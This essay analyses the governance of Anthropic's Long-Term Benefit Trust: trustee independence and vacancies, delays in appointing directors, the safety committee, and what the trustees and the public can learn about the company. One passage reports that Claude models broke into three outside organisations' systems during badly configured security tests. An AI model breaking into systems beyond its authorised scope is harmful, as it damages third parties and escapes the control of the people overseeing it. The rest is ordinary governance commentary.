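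Public officials can therefore act against Anthropic too. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Google's history suggests this kind of enforcement can matter more than a stated purpose. Google's motto "Don't be evil" had no legal force, but the FTC charged the company with privacy violations in 2011 and 2012, and Google paid a $22.5 million penalty in the second case without admitting wrongdoing.

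Consumer law mostly punishes companies for deceiving people or treating them unfairly. It would not stop Anthropic's stockholders from rewriting the Trust, whereas OpenAI has to notify California before it agrees to a comparable change. The attorneys general had their clearest success over a change of this kind, when they prevented OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control.

### Accountability that investors and staff accept

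In 2023, OpenAI's investors and staff had no accepted way to hold its directors to account. Anthropic's investors have one, because its directors owe them duties that Delaware courts have applied for generations. Employees who own shares have the same right to sue as any other stockholder. The stockholder override also gives a large enough group of stockholders another remedy.

The duty to balance also gives both sides in a dispute the same set of interests to argue about. In 2023, Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A director of Anthropic could not rely on that argument alone, because the statute requires directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests, which a collapse would wipe out. The director might still conclude that the danger to the public outweighed those losses.

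This improves on the fifth weakness, but a lawsuit would be too slow to settle a crisis like OpenAI's. Even an urgent case in Delaware usually takes weeks, and the law favours directors so strongly that investors would expect to lose. Investors about to lose billions of dollars might still prefer to threaten the company directly, and staff without shares would have no legal claim under these rules.

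Anthropic has won investors' acceptance partly by giving them rights that the public lacks. It could do more for the public without taking those rights away. Its charter could require an annual public report certified by an outside party, if it does not already. The Trust Agreement could let an independent body go to court when the trustees neglect their duty.

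## How independent are the trustees?

The public cannot sue the trustees, so it must rely on their willingness to act against the company. That willingness depends partly on who chose the trustees and what they stand to gain or lose.

### How trustees get and keep their places

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviewing. Anthropic said it had looked for strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, as Morley and colleagues explained, but they do not need anyone's consent. A Delaware trust institution is also a non-voting "Administrative Trustee", with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

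Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has served since the start. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' essay mentions a way for the company to dismiss an individual trustee. The other trustees can decline to re-elect someone when a term ends, and stockholders who object to the trustees can use the override.

Trustees hold no Anthropic shares and receive none of its profits, and the company pays them only for their time, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* described them as "financially disinterested" in its summary of the prospectus. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported that, according to the filing, the arrangements are meant to minimise the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance.

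This rule is stricter than OpenAI's in 2023, which let a minority of directors hold a stake in the company. A trustee's fee stays the same whatever happens to the share price. Anthropic does not disclose the size of the fee in its announcements of new trustees. A large fee could make trustees reluctant to risk their seats, though people with established careers elsewhere would probably not depend on it.

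### Who has served

Nine people have been trustees, and five of them have left.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Served | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
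| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe | 2023 to April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
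| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank | Since June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 | To become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | Still serving |
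| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | Since October 2026 | Still serving |

Anthropic gave the reasons for Matheny's and Christiano's departures in May 2024, when it announced the first director the trustees had elected. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said only that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", which could mean that they chose to leave or that the other trustees did not re-elect them. Both praised the company's leaders as they left. Robinson wrote that he was glad the company was still run by people who "care deeply about its mission". Their praise could mean that they looked closely and found little to criticise, or that they were never inclined to criticise.

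### The empty seats

The Trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023.

| From | Trustees serving | Empty seats | How long this lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 | 0 | About 3 months |
| December 2023 | 4 | 1 | About 4 months |
| April 2024 | 3 | 2 | About 14 months |
| June 2025 | 4 | 1 | About 7 months |
| 21 January 2026 | 3 | 2 | 5½ months |
| 9 July 2026 | 4 | 1 | Under 4 weeks |
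| August 2026 | 3 | 2 | About 11 weeks |
| 21 October 2026 | 4 | 1 | Still empty a month before the listing |

Two seats were empty in March 2026. Cuéllar filled one vacancy in January, but Bahl and Robinson left, opening two more, and Anthropic announced no other trustee until Bernanke in July. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* confirms the count, naming only Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar as Bernanke's colleagues. Anthropic said at the time that it planned to add another trustee, but Cuéllar left within weeks. Stubbs took one of the two seats then open, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

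Between September 2023 and the listing in November 2026, the Trust spent about 22 of 38 months with two seats empty. The longest such period ran from April 2024 to June 2025, and during it the Trust's right to choose directors grew from one seat to three. The Trust also had only three trustees when Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft prospectus in June 2026, and again on 17 September, when the company merged the Class T shares. Much of the work on the new structure, which apparently reduced the number of directors the trustees can replace alone, therefore happened while the Trust was short of trustees.

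Vacancies matter because there are so few votes. When a trust has three or more trustees, Delaware law lets a majority act unless the trust's documents set a different rule. Under that default rule, with three trustees in office, two could elect or remove a director of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. With four, a motion would need three votes, so a two-two split over removing a director would leave that director in place. The Trust Agreement might set a different rule, but it is not public, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

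Replacements have most likely been slow because suitable people are hard to find and even harder to keep. A trustee needs relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and many people who know AI well have investments in the industry or work for a competitor. Still, the trustees have had since December 2023 to return to full strength, and neither 2023 account of the Trust gives a deadline for filling a seat.

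### Chosen by the company they oversee

The obvious objection is that Anthropic's board picked the people who would oversee it. Since those trustees elect their successors, the board's choices could shape the Trust long after the original trustees have left. The lawyers answered by comparing the trustees to the directors of a hospital or other commercial nonprofit, who commonly appoint their own successors.

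The trustees choose their successors as a hospital's directors do, but hospital directors also answer to regulators and, if the hospital is a charity, to a state attorney general. No public official supervises the trustees in a comparable way. Hospital directors also run the hospital, so when they choose their successors, the body under supervision is not picking its supervisors.

Turnover has weakened the board's original influence. Shah is the only trustee left from the first group, and by July 2026 the company had not directly chosen two of the three people who could elect Bernanke. But Anthropic has had a chance to comment on every candidate. The duty to consult includes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose decisions the directors the Trust appoints may one day have to overrule.

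Anthropic calls the Trust "an independent body", but its lawyers wrote, more accurately, that the Trust's rules preserve "a degree of independence" alongside "a close working relationship" with the company. The lawyers describe the duty to consult as a form of accountability that balances the trustees' independence. Consultation also helps the trustees judge the directors who supervise Amodei, which would be hard for a trustee who had never met him. It does not give him a veto, since the trustees could hear his objections to a candidate and elect that person anyway.

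Nothing public shows that they have ever done so. Dario Amodei praised Fontaine when he joined, and Daniela Amodei praised each of the three later arrivals. In the announcement of his appointment, Fontaine cited his conversations with both Amodeis as evidence that the company took AI's challenges seriously. Dario Amodei said there that he had "long believed" democratic nations must keep their lead in AI, and that Fontaine's appointment would strengthen the Trust. Fontaine may well have held similar views for years before he met Amodei. But a chief executive who comments on every candidate could favour people who already agree with him without ever blocking one who doesn't.

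An outside nominator would reduce this risk. A scientific academy or a group of universities could propose candidates for some seats, and the company could still give its opinion. However, an outside body might nominate people who know little about Anthropic or do not want it to succeed.

### One-year terms

The lawyers defended one-year terms as a way to ensure that trustees re-evaluate one another often. That is a reasonable aim for a body whose members choose one another, because without regular elections a trustee who stopped paying attention could keep a seat for decades.

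The same rule makes it easy to drop a trustee who causes trouble. If one of three trustees wanted to replace a director over a rushed release and the other two disagreed, those two could wait a few months and then not re-elect the third. They would not have to accuse the third trustee of anything, and Anthropic could describe the departure as the end of a term. If the duty to consult applies to re-elections as well as first appointments, the chief executive also gets a chance to comment on every trustee each year.

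Institutions that need to resist pressure usually choose longer terms. At the Federal Reserve, where Bernanke used to work, members of the Board of Governors can serve for up to 14 years, so a president who dislikes their decisions cannot quickly replace them all. Terms that long for the trustees would make a poor choice much harder to correct. A single non-renewable term of four or five years would be a compromise, and no trustee would have to please colleagues or the company in order to stay.

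The trustees have not used their short terms to remove one another quickly. Bahl and Robinson served for more than two years, so the other trustees presumably re-elected them at least twice.

### What a ban on shares leaves out

A trustee can have a financial interest in Anthropic's goodwill without owning its shares, and Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive is the clearest case. When he became a trustee in January 2026, he planned to leave the Carnegie Endowment that July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, a Reuters story.

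Business Standard reported that he was stepping down from the Trust to take the job, so he must have discussed it while still a trustee. There is no evidence that those discussions affected his work on the Trust. The company had good reason to want a former judge who had worked for three presidents, and a spokesperson called him a consensus builder. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic, where executives are likely to receive shares, has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Neither 2023 account of the Trust mentions a waiting period before a trustee can join the company. Requiring a year or two between the roles would remove most of that incentive.

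Donations are a less visible problem. Kahn reported that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will give money to philanthropic organisations. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price, and the founders have pledged roughly $100 billion of their own to charity. Shah runs a charity and Fontaine runs a nonprofit think tank. If either organisation sought money from the fund or the founders, its chief executive would have an interest in Anthropic's success and its leaders' approval, despite owning no shares.

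Matheny resigned because of his employer's work, not his own investments, which shows that at least one trustee took this kind of conflict seriously. A published rule that barred trustees' employers from taking Anthropic's money, or required trustees to disclose such payments, would let outsiders check whether other trustees do the same.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

Another worry was that the first trustees came from the same social circle as the founders. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Robinson led Effective Ventures US, which housed several of the movement's organisations, and later became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Christiano had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Anthropic's founders.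 People who share friends, colleagues and beliefs with a company's leaders may trust them too readily, even if they have no money at stake.

Shared beliefs can also help trustees oversee the company. A trustee who had spent years worrying about catastrophic risks from AI was more likely than an ordinary company director to object if Anthropic neglected those risks. Anthropic said it had chosen the first trustees partly for their understanding of them.

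The later appointments have mostly resolved the complaint that the trustees came from a closed circle, but they have also left the Trust without specialists in AI safety. Of the four trustees serving in October 2026, Shah comes from global health, Fontaine from national security, Bernanke from economics and Stubbs from physics. None has made a career of studying how to keep AI systems under control. After reading the prospectus, the blogger thezvi wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus still listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, according to NDTV Profit. Christiano, who was the best-qualified trustee in that field, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

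Anthropic's answer, repeated when it announced Fontaine and Cuéllar, is that the effects of advanced AI will reach well beyond technology to global health, international security and society. Shah argued in January that the Trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between nations. Daniela Amodei said that Stubbs, whose team found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs also uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results when a model gives different answers to the same question.

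This is a good argument for a mixed group, and experienced institutional leaders could have helped OpenAI's directors, whose haste Sutskever blamed on inexperience. Bernanke has led an institution through a financial crisis, and Stubbs spent six years as Harvard's dean of science. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, not test models, so judgement about people matters a great deal. But the argument does not explain why a five-seat body with an empty seat should have no AI safety specialist. One example Anthropic gave in 2023 of the Trust's work was making sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks. A trustee who cannot assess those checks has to rely on the company or outside advisers to tell whether a director is doing that part of the job well.

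### Compared with OpenAI's board

Like Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues, but they were far less independent of management. Altman was a director and could vote on new ones, while Amodei can only give the trustees his opinion. Half of OpenAI's directors worked for the company, whereas no trustee may be part of Anthropic's management. Cuéllar had to give up his seat as a trustee to take a job at Anthropic.

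OpenAI's independent directors had outside interests too. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service called Poe that overlapped with OpenAI's own products. Reid Hoffman had resigned earlier in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, much as Matheny later left the Trust over RAND's work. Each departure left a small body without an experienced member, and the seat stayed empty for a long time.

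OpenAI's first weakness was a small and depleted board, and the Trust has also been depleted. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, three of its nine seats (33%) were empty, all for less than a year. The Trust has had two of its five seats (40%) empty for most of its existence. Like OpenAI's board, it also depends on a few individuals, because one resignation or change of mind can alter the result when only three people vote.

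The Trust avoids the mix of supervisors and employees that made OpenAI's board fragile. Sutskever could not easily hold out against colleagues when their jobs and shares, and his own, were at risk. Trustees do not work alongside Anthropic's staff and would not lose their livelihoods in a strike or mass resignation. Empty trustee seats are also less immediately dangerous than empty board seats, because Anthropic's directors stay in office and can keep governing without the Trust.

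Trustee vacancies matter if a director has to be replaced, because only the trustees can start the process for a Class T seat. In early October 2026, according to loops, one of the Trust's four seats on the board was vacant and the Trust had only three members. A fixed deadline for filling trustee seats, after which an outside body would make the appointment, would keep vacancies short and give the trustees a reason to act before somebody else chose their colleague.

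## How has the Trust used its powers so far?

The Trust has been as slow to fill seats on Anthropic's board as it has been to fill its own trustee seats. By Anthropic's count, the directors it had appointed did not become a majority until April 2026, and one of them left 38 days later. The trustees also advise the company on safety, but outsiders know very little about their advice.

### The directors and the reasons for choosing them

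| Director | Announced | Background | Who chose them, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | 29 May 2024; left 22 May 2026 | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings | 28 May 2025 | Co-founder and chairman of Netflix, and its chief executive for over 25 years | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | 13 February 2026 | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper; deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term | Not stated |
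| Vas Narasimhan | 14 April 2026 | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |

The reasons for choosing Kreps were mostly commercial. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* emphasised his experience of building large technology businesses and the company's growing base of corporate customers. Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, said Kreps would guide the company "through the scale that is to come" while upholding its commitment to safe AI. Kreps may have been a good choice, but any ordinary investor would have valued the same experience, so his appointment is weak evidence that the trustees look for something stockholders don't.

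Shah's reasons for choosing Hastings were closer to the Trust's purpose. He cited Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Anthropic pointed to Hastings's recent $50 million gift to Bowdoin College for research on how AI will change work, relationships and education. Hastings also had experience on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft.

Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Daniela Amodei compared this to Anthropic's task of getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale, and Shah praised his record of "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". Of the four, Narasimhan has the most relevant experience of deciding whether a product is safe enough to release, because a drug company must run trials and satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug.

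Anthropic (2026) described Liddell as experienced in technology, public service and corporate governance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) highlighted his role in taking General Motors public. That experience would soon be useful, as Anthropic filed the first draft of its own prospectus in June.

### Who appointed Chris Liddell?

Anthropic said the Trust appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, and quoted Shah each time. It did not say the Trust appointed Liddell, only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board between them. It quoted Daniela Amodei and Liddell rather than Shah.

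Two months later, when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic wrote that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". The board then had seven members, so a majority meant four. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of them, and the fourth must be either Liddell or someone already on the board.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AI Lab Watch's 2024 post about the Trust first inferred that the Trust must have appointed Liddell without announcing it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the post, thought Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei. He believed that ordinary stockholders had originally controlled her seat, that it had passed to the Trust in November 2024, and that the trustees had never replaced her. He could not recall a clean source, but his explanation convinced the commenter.

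Anthropic's wording fits Liddell somewhat better. If the fourth director was Daniela Amodei, the Trust already had three of five directors when Hastings joined in May 2025, and Anthropic had little reason to announce a majority eleven months later. (The majority would have lapsed when Liddell became the sixth director, so "now" could mean that the Trust had regained it.) If the fourth director was Liddell, the Trust had three of six directors in February and four of seven in April, its first majority. It would also be odd to call Daniela Amodei "Trust-appointed" just because the trustees had left her on the board.

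Liddell probably holds a Class T seat now, whoever chose him in February. Daniela Amodei has one of the stockholders' seats under the new structure, according to the Reuters story about the draft prospectus. Investors chose Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the only other director known to have been on the board that spring. That leaves Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell for the Trust, plus the seat that was still vacant in early October.

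### How long the seats waited

Before Kreps arrived, four of the five seats on Anthropic's board were filled, by the two Amodeis, Razavi and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that supports work on AI safety. According to Stein-Perlman, the plan was for the Trust to elect a fifth director and later to replace Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei. But Muehlhauser stepped down when Kreps was appointed, to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, so the board still had four members.

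| Seat | When the Trust gained the right to fill it | When the Trust filled it | Delay | Who held it in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023; first trustees announced in September | May 2024 (Kreps) | At least 8 months | Nobody |
| Second | July 2024 | May 2025 (Hastings) | About 10 months | Nobody |
| Third | November 2024 | February 2026 (Liddell) or April 2026 (Narasimhan) | 15 or 17 months | Probably Daniela Amodei |
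| Kreps's seat, after he left | May 2026 | Still vacant in early October 2026 | More than 4 months | Nobody |

One of the five seats was therefore empty from at least September 2023 until May 2025, about 20 months. The table's entry for the third seat relies on Stein-Perlman's claim about Daniela Amodei. If that claim is correct, an executive whom the board supervises spent more than a year in a seat that the trustees could have given to an outsider. The trustees may have decided that she was the best person for it, but Anthropic never announced such a decision.

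Kreps announced on LinkedIn that he had stepped down, according to a commenter on the AI Lab Watch post. His departure left six directors, half of them appointed by the Trust. He left about a week before the first anniversary of Hastings's appointment and shortly before the company filed its first draft prospectus, so the Trust's appointees were not a majority of the board during much of the work on the new share structure.

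Anthropic still kept its public 2023 promise of a Trust-appointed board majority within four years. The Trust reached that majority in April 2026, about 17 months before the deadline but also about 17 months after the charter first gave it the right to one.

### Why did it take so long?

Anthropic did not explain the timing of the appointments in any of its four announcements. The first appointment, of Kreps, drew suspicion because it came soon after Stein-Perlman had publicly asked whether the Trust had elected anybody. One commenter was about 75% confident that Anthropic had timed the announcement to head off bad publicity, and took this as a sign that the appointment was overdue. Stein-Perlman guessed that the timing was a coincidence or a response to questions from inside the company. When Time published the schedule of seats the same week, he wrote that he no longer cared about the fundraising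 milestones, because the Trust was about to gain its second and third seats anyway.

The trustees' right to fill a board seat does not require them to fill it by a set date. Good candidates are busy and often have to resolve conflicts of interest first, such as shares in a competitor, and a hastily chosen director can do more harm than an empty seat. Trustees can also keep a list of people to appoint at short notice in a crisis, in which case the number of filled seats would understate their readiness. Whether Anthropic's trustees keep such a list is unknown.

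The shortage of trustees probably slowed the search for directors too. Only three trustees were serving during the whole wait for the second seat, and they had to find both new trustees and new directors.

These explanations are convincing for a wait of a few months, but less so for the third seat, which took more than a year even though the Trust had other candidates to learn from and Anthropic was growing faster than almost any company before it. By then the trustees were probably content with the board they had. That could be a sound judgement, but it is odd for a body meant to appoint directors whom stockholders would not have chosen.

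### Business leaders and AI safety

None of the four new directors has made a career of studying the dangers of AI. Stein-Perlman objected early, wishing that Muehlhauser's successor had been someone focused on safety. He thought it might be "quite concerning" that the Trust had lost its own two AI safety experts and was "putting non-AI-safety people on the board". The complaint is stronger now that there have been four appointments, since it originally rested on one.

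Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also doubts that the Trust is an AI safety body. This matters partly because, in his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models speed up the development of their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Directors may therefore have to decide how much of that work to give the models, and on what evidence. Experience of running Netflix or managing General Motors' finances offers little help with the technical part of that decision.

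Since Muehlhauser left, the directors who know the most about AI have been the Amodeis. The other directors can tell whether an argument is coherent or a manager is evasive, but to judge whether a safety test was any good, they must rely on people who work for the chief executive or hire an adviser.

There is still a good case for directors like Liddell and Hastings, since inexperience contributed to the defeat of OpenAI's board. Liddell has held senior jobs at several very large organisations, including the White House. Investors and staff would find it harder to dismiss a decision by him and the chief executive of Novartis as the work of people who do not understand business. If the Trust's directors ever had to block a release that everyone else wanted, their reputations would give them more time to defend the decision.

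Directors who have run companies may also sympathise with a chief executive under pressure to ship a product, which could make them slow to act on a warning. Their experience could instead make them harder to fool, because they know how executives present bad news to a board. The public record does not show which applies at Anthropic, where the new directors have not openly opposed management on anything.

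The Trust has had several seats to fill, so it could have chosen three business leaders and one specialist in AI safety. The seat that Kreps left gave the trustees another chance to appoint such a specialist. If that is the seat that needs the nominating committee's consent, however, the founders will have a say in who fills it.

### The safety and risk committee

By the time of the listing, Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee. KSL reported, based on the October prospectus, that its members were Narasimhan and Liddell and that Hastings was the lead independent director. A lead independent director usually speaks for the directors outside management when an executive chairs the board.

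The committee makes two directors responsible for safety, so that it does not get lost among the full board's other business. Both members come from outside the company, and if Liddell holds a Class T seat, the trustees can influence the committee through their power over its members. Narasimhan's work on drug approvals also suits the job, but the committee lacks AI expertise. By contrast, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs the equivalent committee at the OpenAI Foundation, and by his account it has caused delays. Anthropic's committee has no comparable public record, though it also became public more recently.

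If the only two members disagreed about a release, neither could outvote the other, and the question would go to a board where the Trust might not have a majority. A third member with a background in testing AI systems would solve both problems, and the trustees could add one by choosing someone with that background for the vacant seat.

### Advice on the Responsible Scaling Policy

In January 2026 Anthropic described the trustees' role as selecting directors and "advising the Board and leadership" on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October that they advise on major decisions about AI's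 risks and effects on society.

The best-documented part of this role concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for testing its models and adding safeguards as they become more capable. An early version, which Stein-Perlman quoted in the comments on his post, required Anthropic to share its safety evaluation results promptly with the board and the Trust. A designated officer had to report to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy, noting any deficiencies. Anthropic was also supposed to consult the Trust about changes to the policy. Stein-Perlman welcomed these duties but thought them much less important than power over board seats, since Anthropic can ignore advice.

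In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This was the most important change for anyone who expected the Trust to hold the company to promises that hurt its business.

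The Trust had three members at the time, one of whom had joined a month earlier. It is not known whether they supported the rewrite, opposed it or asked for amendments. Shah's statement on Narasimhan's appointment, seven weeks later, was about balancing stockholders' interests with the mission and did not mention the policy.

The trustees did not use their strongest power, removing directors, in response to the change. All six directors whom Anthropic had named in February were still on the board in April, and a dismissal would have been hard to hide. So the trustees either accepted the change or did not think it justified removing a director. A respectable argument for accepting it is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic had not moved far from that view by October. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a commitment to admit outside evaluators,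 but to slow down in other ways only if the whole industry did.

### The break-ins of 2026

At the end of July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

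A company might want independent overseers for an event like this. Four trustees were in office when Anthropic made the disclosure. One of them, Cuéllar, left five days later to become an Anthropic executive. The accounts of the Trust cited above don't record what the trustees asked the company, what they recommended, or whether they had any part in the decision to pause.

The trustees may have had a good deal of influence despite their public silence. Advisers who want a chief executive to be frank with them usually keep their advice private, and the best time to change a policy is before anyone outside has seen a draft. The power to remove directors can also influence them without being used, because directors who know the trustees are unhappy have a reason to respond. If the trustees had insisted on the August pause, the public would probably not have learned of their role.

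The Trust's public record would look the same if its trustees had been passive. They could read the quarterly reports, attend the meetings, approve the next appointment without objecting, and still be accurately described by Anthropic as advisers on major decisions. The lack of public resignations in protest is also ambiguous, since trustees who saw nothing wrong and trustees who did not look closely would both have stayed or left quietly.

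The appointments are better evidence, because Anthropic has to announce new directors. The trustees were slow to make them and chose people a conventional nominating committee might well have picked. This makes vigorous private oversight only slightly less likely, since a trustee who struggles to recruit a director can still ask hard questions at a board meeting. Outsiders would learn far more from a short public account each year of the subjects the trustees had advised on, and whether the company had followed the advice, than from another announcement of a new director.

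## What can the Trust find out, and what can the public find out about it?

The trustees need to know what Anthropic is doing to advise it well or to know when to replace a director. Under the 2023 design they could ask the company for almost anything, though it could refuse some requests. The public has no such right, and it learned some of the Trust's most important rules from journalists and a blogger.

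### What the trustees can ask for

The trustees' agreement with the company gives them "a broad power to request any information or resources" reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. Because that purpose includes the interests of everyone Anthropic affects, few subjects fall outside it. A trustee could presumably ask for a model's safety test results, the minutes of a board meeting or the terms of a large contract.

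The Trust's right to resources may matter as much as its right to information. OpenAI's directors had no staff and relied on screenshots. If Anthropic has to lend the trustees an engineer's time or pay for an outside expert, they can check what managers tell them. The lawyers did not list what counts as a resource.

The lawyers gave two examples of grounds on which the company may refuse a request. It can protect confidential customer information, and it can avoid "clearly unreasonable expense or effort" that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust. The wording about expense favours the trustees, since Anthropic could not use it to refuse a request that was merely costly or annoying. The exception for customer information limits the trustees more, because much of the harm Claude could do would happen while customers were using it. If the trustees asked whether a government agency was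 using Claude to plan military operations, Anthropic might be able to refuse, or to answer without naming the agency. The agreement may also contain grounds that the lawyers did not mention.

The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice, without having to ask, of certain board actions that could materially affect Anthropic's business or organisation. Anthropic called these clauses "protective provisions", a term investors in young companies usually use for a right to veto a sale of the company or a new class of stock. As Anthropic described them, the Trust's provisions require only notice. Notice still helps if it gives the trustees time to replace directors before the board acts. The only known notice period is five days, for a sale of stock carrying half the votes.

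These rights are part of the 2023 design. Press accounts of the listing do not mention them, so Anthropic may have kept or changed them when it rewrote the charter.

### What the rights leave out

OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, although Delaware law generally lets directors inspect a company's records for purposes related to their job. They did not know what to look for, and a request would have alerted Altman. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty, because the company's managers would learn from a request what the trustees are worried about.

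A right to advance notice like the Trust's might not have helped OpenAI's board learn of the ChatGPT launch beforehand. The Trust's right covers actions by the company's board, and OpenAI's management launched ChatGPT without involving the board.

Regular reports are a better remedy, because trustees get them without having to know what to ask. The quarterly reports on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are probably their best routine source, if Anthropic kept them when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Managers presumably also brief the trustees before asking for their advice. But the people who write the reports and briefings work for the chief executive.

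Trustees also have less direct access to the company than directors do. They often attend board meetings, but neither 2023 account of the Trust mentions a right to attend. The directors they elect see the board's papers, but owe the company a duty of confidentiality that may limit what they can tell the trustees.

The company itself first decides whether an exception allows it to refuse a request. Trustees who disagreed could go to court over the agreement, or threaten to remove directors who supported the refusal. The threat would be quicker, though the listing apparently weakened it.

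The most serious omission in the 2023 accounts is any confidential way for Anthropic's employees to contact the trustees, or any protection for those who do. OpenAI's directors had evidence against Altman only because Sutskever and Murati supplied it. California law requires large AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but the trustees are neither. An employee could write to a trustee anyway, but would first have to work out whether that breached a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could easily set up a dedicated address and promise in writing not to retaliate. This would help the trustees more than a broader right to ask questions, because staff often know about a problem before anyone outside the company could ask about it.

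### How the public learned about the Trust

| Date | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The trustees' names and an outline of their powers | Anthropic |
| October 2023 | The trustees' information rights, their duty to consult the company, and stockholders' right to enforce the Trust | Anthropic's lawyers |
| May 2024 | The dates on which the Trust would gain its seats | Time, which reviewed the incorporation documents |
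| 2024 | The votes needed to change the Trust's powers | Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware |
| September 2026 | The founder share and the planned division of board seats | The Information and Reuters |
| 26 October 2026 | The full prospectus | Anthropic |

Anyone can order Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware, so it was never secret. But few people know that or would read it, and Stein-Perlman advised his readers not to bother.

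Brian Israel told Time in an interview that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so neither would count towards a supermajority that could change the Trust. He said the same of holders of Series B stock. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, had originally bought much of that stock. Israel's statements answered one of Stein-Perlman's main worries about the override, and Anthropic could have included this information in the 2023 announcement.

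Anthropic was slower to share awkward news. Vox had reported that the Trust would elect a director in the autumn of 2023. The Trust did not, and Anthropic announced no appointment until the following May, when it also explained why Jason Matheny had left the Trust five months earlier. After Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's criticism noticed that Anthropic still linked to a page that described the Trust's board majority as still to come.

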